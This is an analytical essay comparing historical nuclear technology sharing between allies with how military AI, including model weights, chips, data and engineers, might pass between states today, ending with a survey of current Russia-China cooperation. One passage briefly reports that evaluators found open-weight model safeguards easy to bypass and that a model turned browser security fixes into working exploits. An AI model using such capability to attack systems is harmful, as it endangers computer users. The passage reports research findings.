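The Chinese case supports half of Fuhrmann's claim. China's leaders approved the weapons programme two days before Moscow announced its civilian help, so the help cannot have tempted them into it. It did make the work easier, because the weapons programme later needed people who had trained at the reactor outside Beijing. The restraints that Miller describes barely existed for China in the 1950s. No international inspectors watched the Soviet-supplied reactor, and China, already under a Western embargo, had little trade left to lose. With other clients, by contrast, Moscow used fuel supplies and safeguards to keep control of their programmes.

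Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), examines why nuclear programmes fail. All seven states that tried to build a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten that tried from the 1970s onwards, only three had succeeded, and they had taken 17 years on average. Hymans blames bad management. He thinks scientists work well when they control their own work and badly when rulers interfere. Interference is most common in what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where power depends more on a ruler's personal favour than on rules. Foreign help therefore benefits a well-run programme much more than a badly run one, which it can even harm. He argues that international cooperation gave Yugoslav scientists a way to emigrate, so too few were left when Tito ordered a bomb after India's 1974 nuclear test.

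The political scientist Alexander Montgomery tested this idea statistically in a 2013 chapter, "Stop Helping Me". Hymans reports that the results supported his own view over Fuhrmann's. But Montgomery had to build his measure of neo-patrimonial rule from parts of a general dataset on political regimes, and Hymans would prefer a more direct measure.

*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a collection of reviews of Hymans's book with his reply, includes criticism or qualification of both men's arguments. Fuhrmann could think of no clear case apart from Yugoslavia in which foreign help had driven talent away. Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Iraq under Saddam Hussein had failed to build a nuclear weapon but succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons. He also thought that politicians had interfered more in Mao's bomb project, which succeeded, than in Saddam's.

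Hymans chose China because it was a hard case for his theory. Mao's rule was highly personal, but China tested a bomb less than ten years after deciding to build one. Hymans argues that Nie Rongzhen shielded the scientists, and that Mao competed with a faction around Liu Shaoqi, China's president, which favoured more orderly government. The programme did well when Liu's faction was stronger and badly when Mao's was. The point about Nie is convincing, and Zhou Enlai's 1962 commission shows similar care in management. The point about factions is less useful, because the theory is difficult to disprove if an observer can reclassify a government once its project has worked.

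China also gives some support to the idea that help can get in the way, because unreliable Soviet aid wasted some of its engineers' time, though it saved them more. Kroenig's results suggest a way to reconcile the two views. In his model, having a certain level of industry raised the risk of acquiring a bomb about thirtyfold, far more than foreign help did. China had physicists, a growing steel industry and a protected programme, so it could use what Moscow sent.

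### The United States and Britain

At first Britain had more to teach the United States about atomic weapons. In 1941 a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade Washington to begin a full-scale programme. By the end of 1942 the Americans were well ahead and were restricting what they told the British, partly because some officials suspected that Britain wanted commercial advantages after the war.

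Winston Churchill pressed President Roosevelt to restore cooperation, and in August 1943 they signed the Quebec Agreement. Each government promised never to use the bomb against the other. Each also promised not to use it against anyone else, or pass information to a third party, without the other's consent. Churchill also let the American president decide what industrial benefit Britain could take from the work after the war. About twenty British scientists then went to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, but the United States kept the British out of its plutonium production plants.

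In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that cooperation would continue after Japan's defeat. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement. In August 1946 the McMahon Act made it illegal to share secret nuclear information with any foreign state. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, had not known about the Quebec Agreement and later told Churchill that the law would have been different if he had.

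British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested the bomb in October 1952. Britain and the United States had restored a little cooperation in 1948, when Britain gave up its say over American use of the bomb and let the United States have more of their jointly controlled uranium in return for limited information. Talks on a fuller arrangement collapsed in 1950, when the British arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs. He had gone to Los Alamos with the British team and passed the bomb's secrets to Moscow.

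The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made Washington more willing to share nuclear weapons information with Britain. On 25 October, ten days after Moscow signed its nuclear agreement with Beijing, Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to change the law. Britain exploded its first true hydrogen bomb two weeks later. In 1958 Congress allowed the sharing of weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, a condition only Britain met. The two governments signed a defence agreement that July, and it remains in force.

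Washington shared nuclear weapons information fully with Britain only once Britain had its own bomb and refusing no longer prevented anything. Moscow was in the same position after China's nuclear test in October 1964, and Khrushchev lost power that same week. Zhou Enlai went to see the new Soviet leaders in November, but Malinovsky, still defence minister, suggested to a member of the delegation that the Chinese should get rid of Mao as the Soviets had got rid of Khrushchev, and relations did not recover.

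### Germany and the Soviet Union

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having tanks, military aircraft or chemical weapons. The Soviet Union was diplomatically isolated and short of modern industry. The two governments restored relations at Rapallo in 1922, and their armies then arranged a secret exchange. The Germans could train and test weapons in the Soviet Union, out of sight of Allied inspectors, while the Red Army got instruction and a look at German technology. Both armies also resented the new Polish state, which held territory each wanted back.

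German pilots trained at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, from 1925. The German and Soviet armies later opened a tank school near Kazan and a chemical weapons testing ground on the Volga. Germany had the better engineers and the Soviet Union controlled the sites where they worked, so it is harder to say which of them was the supplier.

Neither side trusted the other. In 1923 the Soviet leadership backed plans for a communist uprising in Germany while Soviet officers were negotiating with the German army. Soviet officers complained that the Germans brought old equipment and kept their best designs at home. The German army had reason to hold back, since it might one day have to fight the men it was teaching.

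The Manchester Guardian exposed the partnership in December 1926. The report helped bring down a German government, but the partnership continued until 1933, ending within months of Hitler taking power. The immediate reason was Hitler's hostility to communism, but Germany was also about to rearm openly and needed the secret sites less.

The schools had trained only a few hundred Germans, but some became instructors and commanders in the forces Hitler built. The historian Ian Johnson argues in *Faustian Bargain* (2021) that the cooperation was important to German rearmament and to the war that followed. Hitler and Stalin cooperated again in 1939 to divide Poland, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The contacts of the 1920s also did lasting damage to the Red Army by making it easier for Stalin to accuse Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, one of its most capable commanders, of conspiring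 with Germany. Tukhachevsky was shot in 1937.

### China, Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan began working towards a bomb after India defeated it in the war of 1971. It arranged to buy a plutonium plant from France, but American pressure later disrupted the deal. By then Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had brought home enrichment technology he had taken from a company in the Netherlands.

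China helped Pakistan get what its weapons program still lacked. Kroenig dates this assistance to 1981–86 and lists a weapon design, a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium and help with enrichment. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. Michael, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, puts the uranium at 50 kilograms and writes that Khan gave China advanced European enrichment technology in return. Moscow had given China neither a weapon design nor weapons-grade uranium.

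China and Pakistan both regarded India and the Soviet Union as adversaries. Kroenig's theory also explains why Beijing had little to fear from a Pakistani bomb. Their shared border runs through very high mountains, and they had settled it in 1963. According to Kroenig, Pakistan probably assembled its first weapon in 1990, and it tested one in 1998. China did not end its nuclear aid abruptly. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked international safeguards, but it continued to build civilian reactors in Pakistan.

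Khan's network then sold or passed on enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002. Libya also received a weapon design, and the papers it surrendered after giving up its programme included Chinese text. North Korea tested its first device in 2006.

The extent of the Pakistani government's responsibility is disputed. At the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, Kroenig argued that Khan had official support and that senior Pakistanis hoped "to impose strategic costs on the United States". The government denied any involvement. The motive Kroenig suggests fits the 1990s, when the United States had imposed sanctions on Pakistan, but not 1987, when the two governments were still working together against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Michael thinks money held the network together, which is a more plausible explanation for the early sales.

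Kroenig describes much of nuclear history as a chain of assistance from Moscow to Beijing, then to Pakistan and on to Khan's customers. The Soviet part is the hardest to trace. Khan's enrichment technology was European, and the Chinese had designed their own bomb. But China had made its weapons-grade uranium at only two plants, and one of them, Lanzhou, used Soviet machines, so some of the uranium it gave Pakistan may have been enriched there. Soviet engineers had left China twenty years earlier, and Moscow had no way to prevent the transfer.

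### Rivalry or authoritarian rule?

| Partners | Shared adversary | What the stronger side held back | How the sharing ended | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China, 1955–60 | United States | Teaching model, hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines | Khrushchev withheld the model in 1959 and withdrew specialists in 1960 | Chinese bomb in 1964, lasting hostility |
| United States and Britain, from 1943 | Germany and Japan, later the Soviet Union | Plutonium production, then nearly everything | Congress banned sharing in 1946 | British bomb in 1952, sharing restored in 1958 |
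| Germany and Soviet Union, 1922–33 | Poland and the victors of 1918 | Germany's newest equipment | The sites closed after Hitler took power | Both rearmed, divided Poland and then fought |
| China and Pakistan, 1980s | India and the Soviet Union | Little, as far as is known | China reduced its help gradually in the 1990s | Pakistani bomb by about 1990, spread to three more states |

The partners in all four cases shared an adversary, but that did not keep the sharing going. Washington cut Britain off a year after their common enemies surrendered, and Moscow cut China off even though the United States, their shared adversary, was as strong as ever.

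The two nuclear cutoffs also came too late to prevent a bomb. Britain tested one about six years after the McMahon Act, and China tested one four years after the Soviet withdrawal. In both countries, the partnership had already trained some of the people who finished the work. In both cases, secrets shared with an ally reached a third country. Fuchs passed them to the Soviet Union as a spy, while China chose to share them with Pakistan.

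Suppliers held back most when the recipient was also a competitor. American officials worried about postwar competition from British industry, German officers might have to fight the Red Army, and Khrushchev was defending Soviet leadership of the communist world. China had no such rivalry with Pakistan, and it gave the most sensitive help of the four suppliers.

The pattern does not follow type of government. The United States and Britain were both democracies, yet the United States broke an agreement with Britain, its closest ally. China was a one-party state and Pakistan was under military rule for most of the 1980s, yet their cooperation had no comparable break. Weimar Germany was a democracy when its army began working with the Soviet Union, although the army kept much of the arrangement secret from parliament. Four cases chosen for contrast cannot show how much rivalry matters, and none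 of the statistical studies examined cutoffs. But the cases are enough to reject the idea that only dictatorships abandon their partners in this way.

Authoritarian rule may have mattered more to whether the partners could repair the damage. A US president could ask Congress to change a law without admitting that he had been wrong about Britain, and British governments had accepted that theirs was the weaker country. Mao would not accept being the weaker partner. He and Khrushchev had also turned a dispute about weapons into one about which of them was the true communist, and neither party could easily compromise on that. The comparison is imperfect, because Sputnik gave Eisenhower a strong reason to mend relations, and Khrushchev's successors had no comparable shock. Estimating how long partnerships between authoritarian states usually last would take many more than four cases.

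## Does military AI pass between states the way nuclear technology did?

Khrushchev could deny China a teaching model of the atomic bomb in 1959 because nobody else would have supplied one. If a government refused to share its best language model with an ally in December 2026, the ally could download one almost as good for free. But to use AI, an army also needs chips, data, engineers, weapons and practice in using them together, and some of these pass between states as slowly as Soviet aid reached the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou.

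### What one state can give another

| Part of military AI | Nearest counterpart in the Soviet aid | Cost of another copy | Can the supplier withhold it? | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The teaching model and its documents | Almost nothing | Only while no open-weight model is as good | No |
| Chips and data centres | Enrichment machines at Lanzhou | High, since the recipient needs every chip | Yes, though smugglers move some | No, but it can stop replacements |
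| Training data, including battlefield recordings | Uranium ore | Almost nothing to copy, a great deal to collect | Yes, and it can release a little at a time | No, but the data go out of date |
| Engineers | Soviet specialists, places at Dubna | Years of training for each person | Yes, and it can limit what they teach | It can recall its own people, but not what they have taught |
| Finished systems such as drones | R-2 and anti-aircraft missiles | The price of each unit, or of a factory to copy it | Yes | No, but it can stop spare parts and software updates |
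| Skill in fitting AI into forces | Training of Chinese missile crews | Each army has to learn for itself | Partly, since outsiders can watch | No |

An AI model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive, whereas Moscow needed 60 railway cars to deliver the R-2 missiles and their equipment. Weights are also closer to a finished product than the documents Moscow promised in 1957. Even with the teaching model of the bomb, China would still have had no bomb until Lanzhou produced enriched uranium, but a state with suitable chips can use an AI model on the day the weights arrive.

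The supplier can also keep the weights and let its partner use the model over a network, as AI companies do with their closed models. The company can then watch for misuse, control access and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute. Khrushchev made a similar offer in 1958, of bombers with Soviet crews. It displeased Beijing, and a government as wary as Mao's would want the weights.

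Chips are the closest match to the Soviet enrichment machines. They supply most of the world's AI compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. A state can use them without knowing how to make them, and they keep working after the supplier stops helping. They are also concentrated in few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72 per cent of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China.

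Battlefield recordings used to train military AI resemble the uranium ore that China had and Soviet industry needed, in that the partner with the raw material may not be the one best able to use it. In an opinion essay, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) calls China "severely deficient" in military training data because it has not fought a war since 1979, and thinks Ukraine has the best. He gives no measure of quality, but only a state at war can record how its enemy's vehicles, decoys and jamming behave. Unlike ore, recordings can be copied, so a state that shares them still has them. They also become outdated, because Ukraine's drone makers now change their products within weeks.

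Military AI can go out of date quickly, which gives the supplier of a finished system power that Moscow lacked. The R-2 missile was already obsolete when it reached China but remained useful there for years. A drone may become useless soon after the enemy changes its jamming, unless the supplier keeps sending new software.

Governments have less control over engineers than Moscow had in 1957, when a party official could send Vorobyev to Beijing. Most leading AI engineers work for companies, which pay better than armies, and they can also leave the country. Ferguson writes that roughly a million people, including many of the best educated, left Russia within months of the invasion of Ukraine.

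### Why AI could spread more easily than the bomb

The political scientist Michael Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He expects a military technology to spread quickly when businesses also want it. Nineteenth-century armies moved troops by rail, but companies built the railways to ship goods, and the networks grew so fast in so many countries that no state could keep an advantage. Few states have stealth technology because it is expensive and has no civilian market. In 2018 Horowitz could not tell which path AI would take. Businesses have since paid for most of its development, so AI looks more likely to spread as railways did.

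The civilian market also makes it harder for a supplier to share only harmless technology. Moscow could distinguish between supplying a research reactor and supplying a bomb, even though China intended to move from one to the other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), point out that nuclear technology is specialized and has visible infrastructure, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. For example, a model that is good at repairing software is usually good at finding flaws that hackers can exploit.

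A state can get an open-weight model without any supplier's consent. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot recall or monitor the copies, and AISI found that the safeguards in recent open-weight models barely hindered its tests. The recipient also avoids the kind of debt that Mao did not want to owe Moscow, and it does not depend on an ally's engineers, who could be called home.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models have made it pointless to debate who should have access to the most dangerous closed ones, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Ferguson similarly writes that drone designs, chips, explosives and open models are already so widespread and easy to conceal that the major powers could not fully control them even if they agreed to try.

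Free models are always behind closed ones, in what the newsletter Interconnects calls "a state of perpetual catch-up", since closed models keep becoming able to do new and more valuable tasks. This gap matters less to a state that has no closed model of its own, because such a state compares the free model with what it had before and with what an ally might give it.

A more serious limit is that published weights do not show how to make the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe. Similarly, the Soviet Union sold China the machines at Lanzhou without all the technology behind them. A state that relies on downloaded models therefore depends on others to release the next one.

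A state that uses open-weight models can draw on several publishers, whereas China depended on one patron, the Soviet Union. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best public closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies had withdrawn all their models that day, a state that used Kimi could have switched to Ergo and lost about 84 days of progress. The Soviet cutoff probably set China back a year or two. This comparison somewhat overstates how easily a state could replace its AI supplier, because Amazon had published Ergo only two days earlier and might not keep publishing models.

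### Why it could spread less easily

Horowitz also described a world in which companies in most countries cannot afford the hardware for developing advanced AI. AI would then spread only deliberately, through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. An ally that could supply chips would matter as much as Moscow did to China in the 1950s.

Scarcity of chips keeps most states from building a frontier model, meaning one of the best available, and from running enough copies to direct a very large drone force, but it does not keep them from having a capable model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding by Somala and Emberson that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. Running larger models is not very expensive either. When AISI had models attempt a simulated attack on a company network, a long attempt cost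 about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Chips are also smuggled. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth into China through Malaysia.

Getting armed forces to change may be a bigger obstacle to the spread of military AI than getting chips. According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must change to use it. Change is hardest when it threatens the force's idea of its main task or the officers with the highest status. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best battleship navy and wanted aircraft mainly to spot for the guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier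 into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

The theory suggests that nuclear weapons were hard to make but fairly easy to absorb. In 1966 China put its nuclear missiles under a new branch, the Second Artillery, so the army and air force could go on much as before. AI applications vary more in how easy they are to absorb. Project Maven, an American programme that uses software to sort drone video, threatens nobody's career. Large swarms of cheap drones would make fighter pilots less important, and Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance to this kind of change for the American military's failure to fund a drone that could fly from carriers by itself.

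The brothers Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argued in 2014 that adoption-capacity theory neglects tactical incentives, meaning how useful a method is against a particular enemy. They used suicide bombing as their example and defended their case in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). The war in Ukraine partly supports both views. Ukraine and Russia both began mass-producing drones once they needed them, which fits the argument about incentives. But Ferguson, who relies partly on figures from Ukrainian officials, attributes Ukraine's greater success to close links between combat units and new companies, and Russia's difficulties to its institutions. Both armies had strong incentives, so something else must explain why they did not adapt equally well.

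An ally can help a military absorb new technology faster by sending people. With Soviet instructors, Chinese crews learned to use the R-2 and the anti-aircraft missiles within months. But these weapons fitted existing military tasks, such as shooting down aircraft, which the Chinese air force already considered worth doing.

Modern weapons are also hard to copy because they are so complex. Gilli and Gilli (2018) point out in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, whereas China has struggled to produce a fighter that rivals America's stealth aircraft, despite opportunities for espionage. They conclude that imitation no longer saves time or money. In War on the Rocks, they explain that a tiny flaw can cause an entire aircraft to fail or expose it to enemy countermeasures.

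Their argument applies well to an advanced combat aircraft that flies itself, but poorly to cheap drones. Ferguson estimates that Ukraine produces and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, and an army that loses drones at that rate can tolerate defects that would ground a stealth fighter. The argument applies least to model weights, because a copy of a file is identical to the original. Copying becomes hard again when an army integrates the model with the rest of its force, because the software has to work with that army's own radios, maps and sensors.

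In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more from widely spreading general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, than from inventing them first. Spreading a technology like electricity takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century the United States rose by training many mechanical engineers and spreading machine-tool methods across its industries, even though others led in much of the science. If military AI behaves like this, a gift of excellent model weights will do little for an army with few people who can use them. China's bomb was a narrower task, and the leadership could gather the people it needed into a single programme.

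Unlike electricity, AI can do some of the engineering needed to install it, which could shorten the delay. Mozilla reports that one closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, can complete about half of a set of tasks that would take a person around 12 hours. An army without enough programmers could use such a model to write the software that connects its sensors, but it would still need officers who know what to ask for and can tell when the result is wrong.

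Sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers for a 1995 article on tacit knowledge. The designers relied on judgement acquired from colleagues and tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs and still took about four years to build a copy. They suggested that if designers stopped passing on their skills, the world could in a sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

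Tacit knowledge probably matters a good deal in training a frontier model, where engineers must judge which data to use and why a costly run is going wrong. It matters much less in running a finished model. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier without an ally sending them instructors, which suggests that this knowledge spreads easily. But they already had many engineers, and some of their progress may come from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A state with few engineers should not expect to do as well.

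### What a gift of weights would be worth

Suppose a government sends an ally the weights of the best closed model on the day of its public release and never sends anything again. Without those weights, the ally would use the best open-weight model. The gift puts the ally ahead until someone publishes an equally good open-weight model, so its lead lasts as long as the lag between closed and open models.

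Raschka measured that lag. For each major open-weight release, he found the first public closed model that scored at least as high on a common index and counted the days between the two releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after its closed match, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. By 3 December the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. At these lags, the gift would keep its lead for about three months, within a range of two to four.

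A lead in AI would probably last longer in cyber operations than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) bases that figure on a comparison of the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The difference between cyber and general ability is not firmly established. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a smaller gap in cyber when it tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, which matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in cyber.

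Any delay in delivery shortens this period. The R-2 missiles reached the Chinese border 66 days after the Soviet Union and China signed the 1957 agreement. If an ally had waited 66 days for Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi K3.1 Pro would already have been available to everyone.

Mozilla's figures can be used to estimate how a donated model would compare with newer ones over a year. They rate each model by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, and open-weight models reach the same length about 4.4 months later. If the donated model can complete 12-hour tasks, then *t* months after the gift the supplier's newest model can complete tasks of 12 × 2^(*t*/5.5) hours, and the best open-weight model can complete tasks of 12 × 2^((*t* − 4.4)/5.5) hours.

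| Months after the gift | The gift | Best open-weight model | Supplier's newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 7 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 12 hours | 9 hours | 15 hours |
| 4.4 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 21 hours |
| 12 | 12 hours | 31 hours | 54 hours |

After a year the ally would have stopped using the gift, because a free model could handle tasks more than twice as long. The supplier's own model could handle tasks 4.5 times as long as the gift could, but only about 1.7 times as long as the free model could. The ally would lose roughly that smaller advantage if the supplier withheld its newest model, so a cutoff is a weak threat. Open models may catch up even sooner, since Mozilla finds that the length of tasks they can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months. At that rate they would match the gift in about three months, close to Raschka's figure.

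Donated chips would keep their value much longer. Large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years in their accounts, and the same chips can run each new open-weight model. Their share of the world's AI compute would shrink, however. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to that compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grows at the same rate, a donation that made up one per cent of it would make up 0.4 per cent after a year and 0.16 per cent after two. But the recipient's absolute capacity would not shrink, and software improvements would let it do more with the same hardware.

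Trained staff might be worth the most in the long run, as they were in the steel plants that Giorcelli and Li studied. AI techniques change faster than steelmaking, so the details a visiting engineer taught would soon be out of date. But people who know how to test, adapt and repair models can use every later release and their own army's data. The recipient has to keep these people, though, and Yugoslavia failed to keep its nuclear scientists.

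### Where the estimate fails

Raschka compares public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a government handed over an unreleased model that was three months ahead of anything on sale, its lead would last about six months instead of three. Only a few governments could offer this, and they would need the cooperation of the company that owned the model.

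Classified data could extend the lead far more. A government might train a model further on its own radar recordings or satellite images of enemy equipment. Companies without that data could not publish an equivalent model, so progress in open-weight models would not reduce the lead. It would last until the enemy changed its equipment or the ally collected similar data itself, which could take weeks for a drone and years for a submarine. Classified data is the part of military AI most like the teaching model, because the supplier can withhold it.

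The tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. On a test of spatial reasoning that used photographs of furniture assembly, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in September 2026. Recognising a vehicle under camouflage is probably closer to that test than to the mostly text-based work behind the three-month figure. The lag has varied over time as well, from 2.2 to 9.8 months by the reckoning in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

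A short lead can also have lasting results, because an ally six months ahead in cyber operations could break into foreign networks and keep its access after everyone else had caught up. Epoch AI tested how quickly an attacker could move by giving GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser at a cost of about $1,000 each. Valuing the gift only by the months of lead it provides leaves out this lasting access, because it treats the gift as worthless once a free model matches it.

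The estimate assumes that companies will keep publishing weights. Their reasons are commercial and could change, and governments could stop them. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. If publication stopped, the best free model would stop improving while closed models continued to improve. Weights given to an ally would then stay ahead of the best free model for as long as the supplier chose to protect that lead, and the ally would again need a patron, as China did in 1957.

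## What are Russia, China and their partners sharing now?

Russia and China exchange drone parts, weapons designs, test data and training, and Russian factories mass-produce an attack drone that came from Iran. Most of this is ordinary arms cooperation. Investigators have documented much less about AI: a public agreement on civilian research, joint academic papers on drones that steer themselves, computer modules in at least one Russian drone, and a Chinese proposal to trade AI for Russian combat experience.

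The evidence is also weaker than for the 1950s. Historians can read the letter in which Moscow withheld the teaching model, but researchers studying the current partnership must rely on customs records, hacked files, captured drones and statements by governments trying to win a war. These sources show more about promises than deliveries.

| What passes | Direction | Main evidence | How firm it is |
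|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research and training | Both ways, with China as the teacher | Joint communiqué, October 2026 | Public agreement, with some exchanges due only in 2027 |
| Algorithms for groups of drones | Both ways | Published academic papers | Firm as research, inferred as weapons work |
| Computer modules for autonomous drones | China to Russia | Ukrainian intelligence documents | Fairly firm, from a party to the war |
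| Combat data for developing AI | Russia to China | Leaked Chinese slides | A proposal, with delivery inferred |
| Command systems | Chinese systems in Russian vehicles | Leaked contracts | Probably genuine as a contract term |
| Designs for rocket-launched drones | Russia to China | Russian trade records | Firm on the documents sent, inferred on their effect |
| Training of troops | Both ways | Press and EU statements, leaked contracts | Fairly firm |
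| Attack-drone production | Iran to Russia, then North Korea | Captured drones, leaked papers, Ukrainian statements | Firm for Russia, weaker for North Korea |

### Civilian AI, by public agreement

China's premier, Li Qiang, met the Russian prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, in St Petersburg on 21 October 2026. China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026) lists AI first among the new fields in which they agreed to cooperate. According to the Chinese text of their joint communiqué, Xinhua's *中俄总理第三十一次定期会晤联合公报* (2026), the two governments agreed to set rules for a committee of experts under their existing working group on AI. They will train engineers and academics together, support joint research projects, build an international school of machine learning and hold a conference in China in 2027. Russian officials will also start studying China's experience with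 "civilian" AI that year.

One of the joint projects is a pilot in federated learning, covering industry, medicine and environmental protection. In federated learning, each institution trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model. Hospitals use the method to protect patients' privacy, and it also suits two states that want a joint model without giving each other their data.

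The label "civilian" doesn't rule out military use, as the Soviet research reactor outside Beijing showed. But under the premiers' agreement, Russia and China are at least openly building contacts through which their AI engineers will get to know one another.

The defence ministries have been vaguer. When the Russian defence minister, Andrei Belousov, visited Beijing on 3 November, he called for more cooperation in military education and in scientific and technological innovation, according to Global Times' *China-Russia military ties advance with significant progress in high-level exchanges* (2026). His host Zhang Shengmin, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces, spoke of "new areas of cooperation that reflect the characteristics of the times". A Chinese military commentator told the same newspaper that these areas included opposing hegemony and upholding a multipolar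 world order, so the phrase does not necessarily refer to AI.

Other statements that month give little further evidence of what Russia and China are sharing. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с президентом РФ В. Путиным в городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin offered deeper cooperation in trade, energy and education when he met Xi Jinping on 18 November. The next day the two presidents and Donald Trump promised a dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. A week later the Chinese and Russian armed forces discussed military relations and the international situation by video, but Xinhua's *Chinese, Russian militaries hold strategic consultation via video link* (2026) names no technology.

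On 26 November, Putin said that Russia would keep relying on sovereign foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models of its own, RT reports in *Путин* (2026). He was speaking at a Moscow conference where Sber, Russia's largest bank, unveiled its new language model, GigaChat 4. Chinese specialists also spoke there, according to Chugueva's *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* (2026). Putin's wish to avoid depending on foreign AI resembles Mao's wish for self-reliance under Soviet protection, but a president's speech is weak evidence of which models Russian engineers use.

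Beijing denies taking sides in the war in Ukraine and has called for peace talks, as CP24's *Chinese, Russian defence officials hail stronger-than-ever ties* (2026) notes. Udinmwen (2026), in *China says it didn't start the war*, reports a similar denial alongside an allegation that a Chinese state-owned company secretly shipped 46 tons of carbon fibre to a sanctioned Russian drone factory, enough for about 1,300 attack drones. The alleged shipment did not involve AI, but Beijing would find it harder to disown than one by a private trader because the state owns the company.

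### Designs, wind tunnels and joint papers

In October 2026, C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates security threats, published *A Marriage of Convenience* (Maggard, 2026), a broad study of the partnership. It divides the cooperation by how soon it brings benefits. In the near term, Russian companies turn to China for components, machine tools and manufacturing to meet wartime demand. In the medium term, state-owned arms makers in both countries share designs and testing. In the long term, academic contacts could turn into lasting joint research on weapons. The study draws on Russian trade records, corporate filings, leaked documents and academic papers (Yurchenko, 2026, *New report tracks how Russia helps China build better drones*).

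Maggard's case study of drone launchers relies on trade records, which are good evidence that something crossed a border but weak evidence of what the recipient learned from it. The records show that SPLAV, Russia's leading maker of multiple rocket launchers, sent technical documents for a "reconnaissance rocket" to the Chinese arms company Norinco in 2014–15. It apparently did so again in April 2022, less than two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The rocket was probably a type that releases a surveillance drone in flight. In March 2025 China unveiled a drone that Norinco's rocket launchers can fire and that can reportedly operate in swarms. Three months later Norinco tested another that a cannon can fire.

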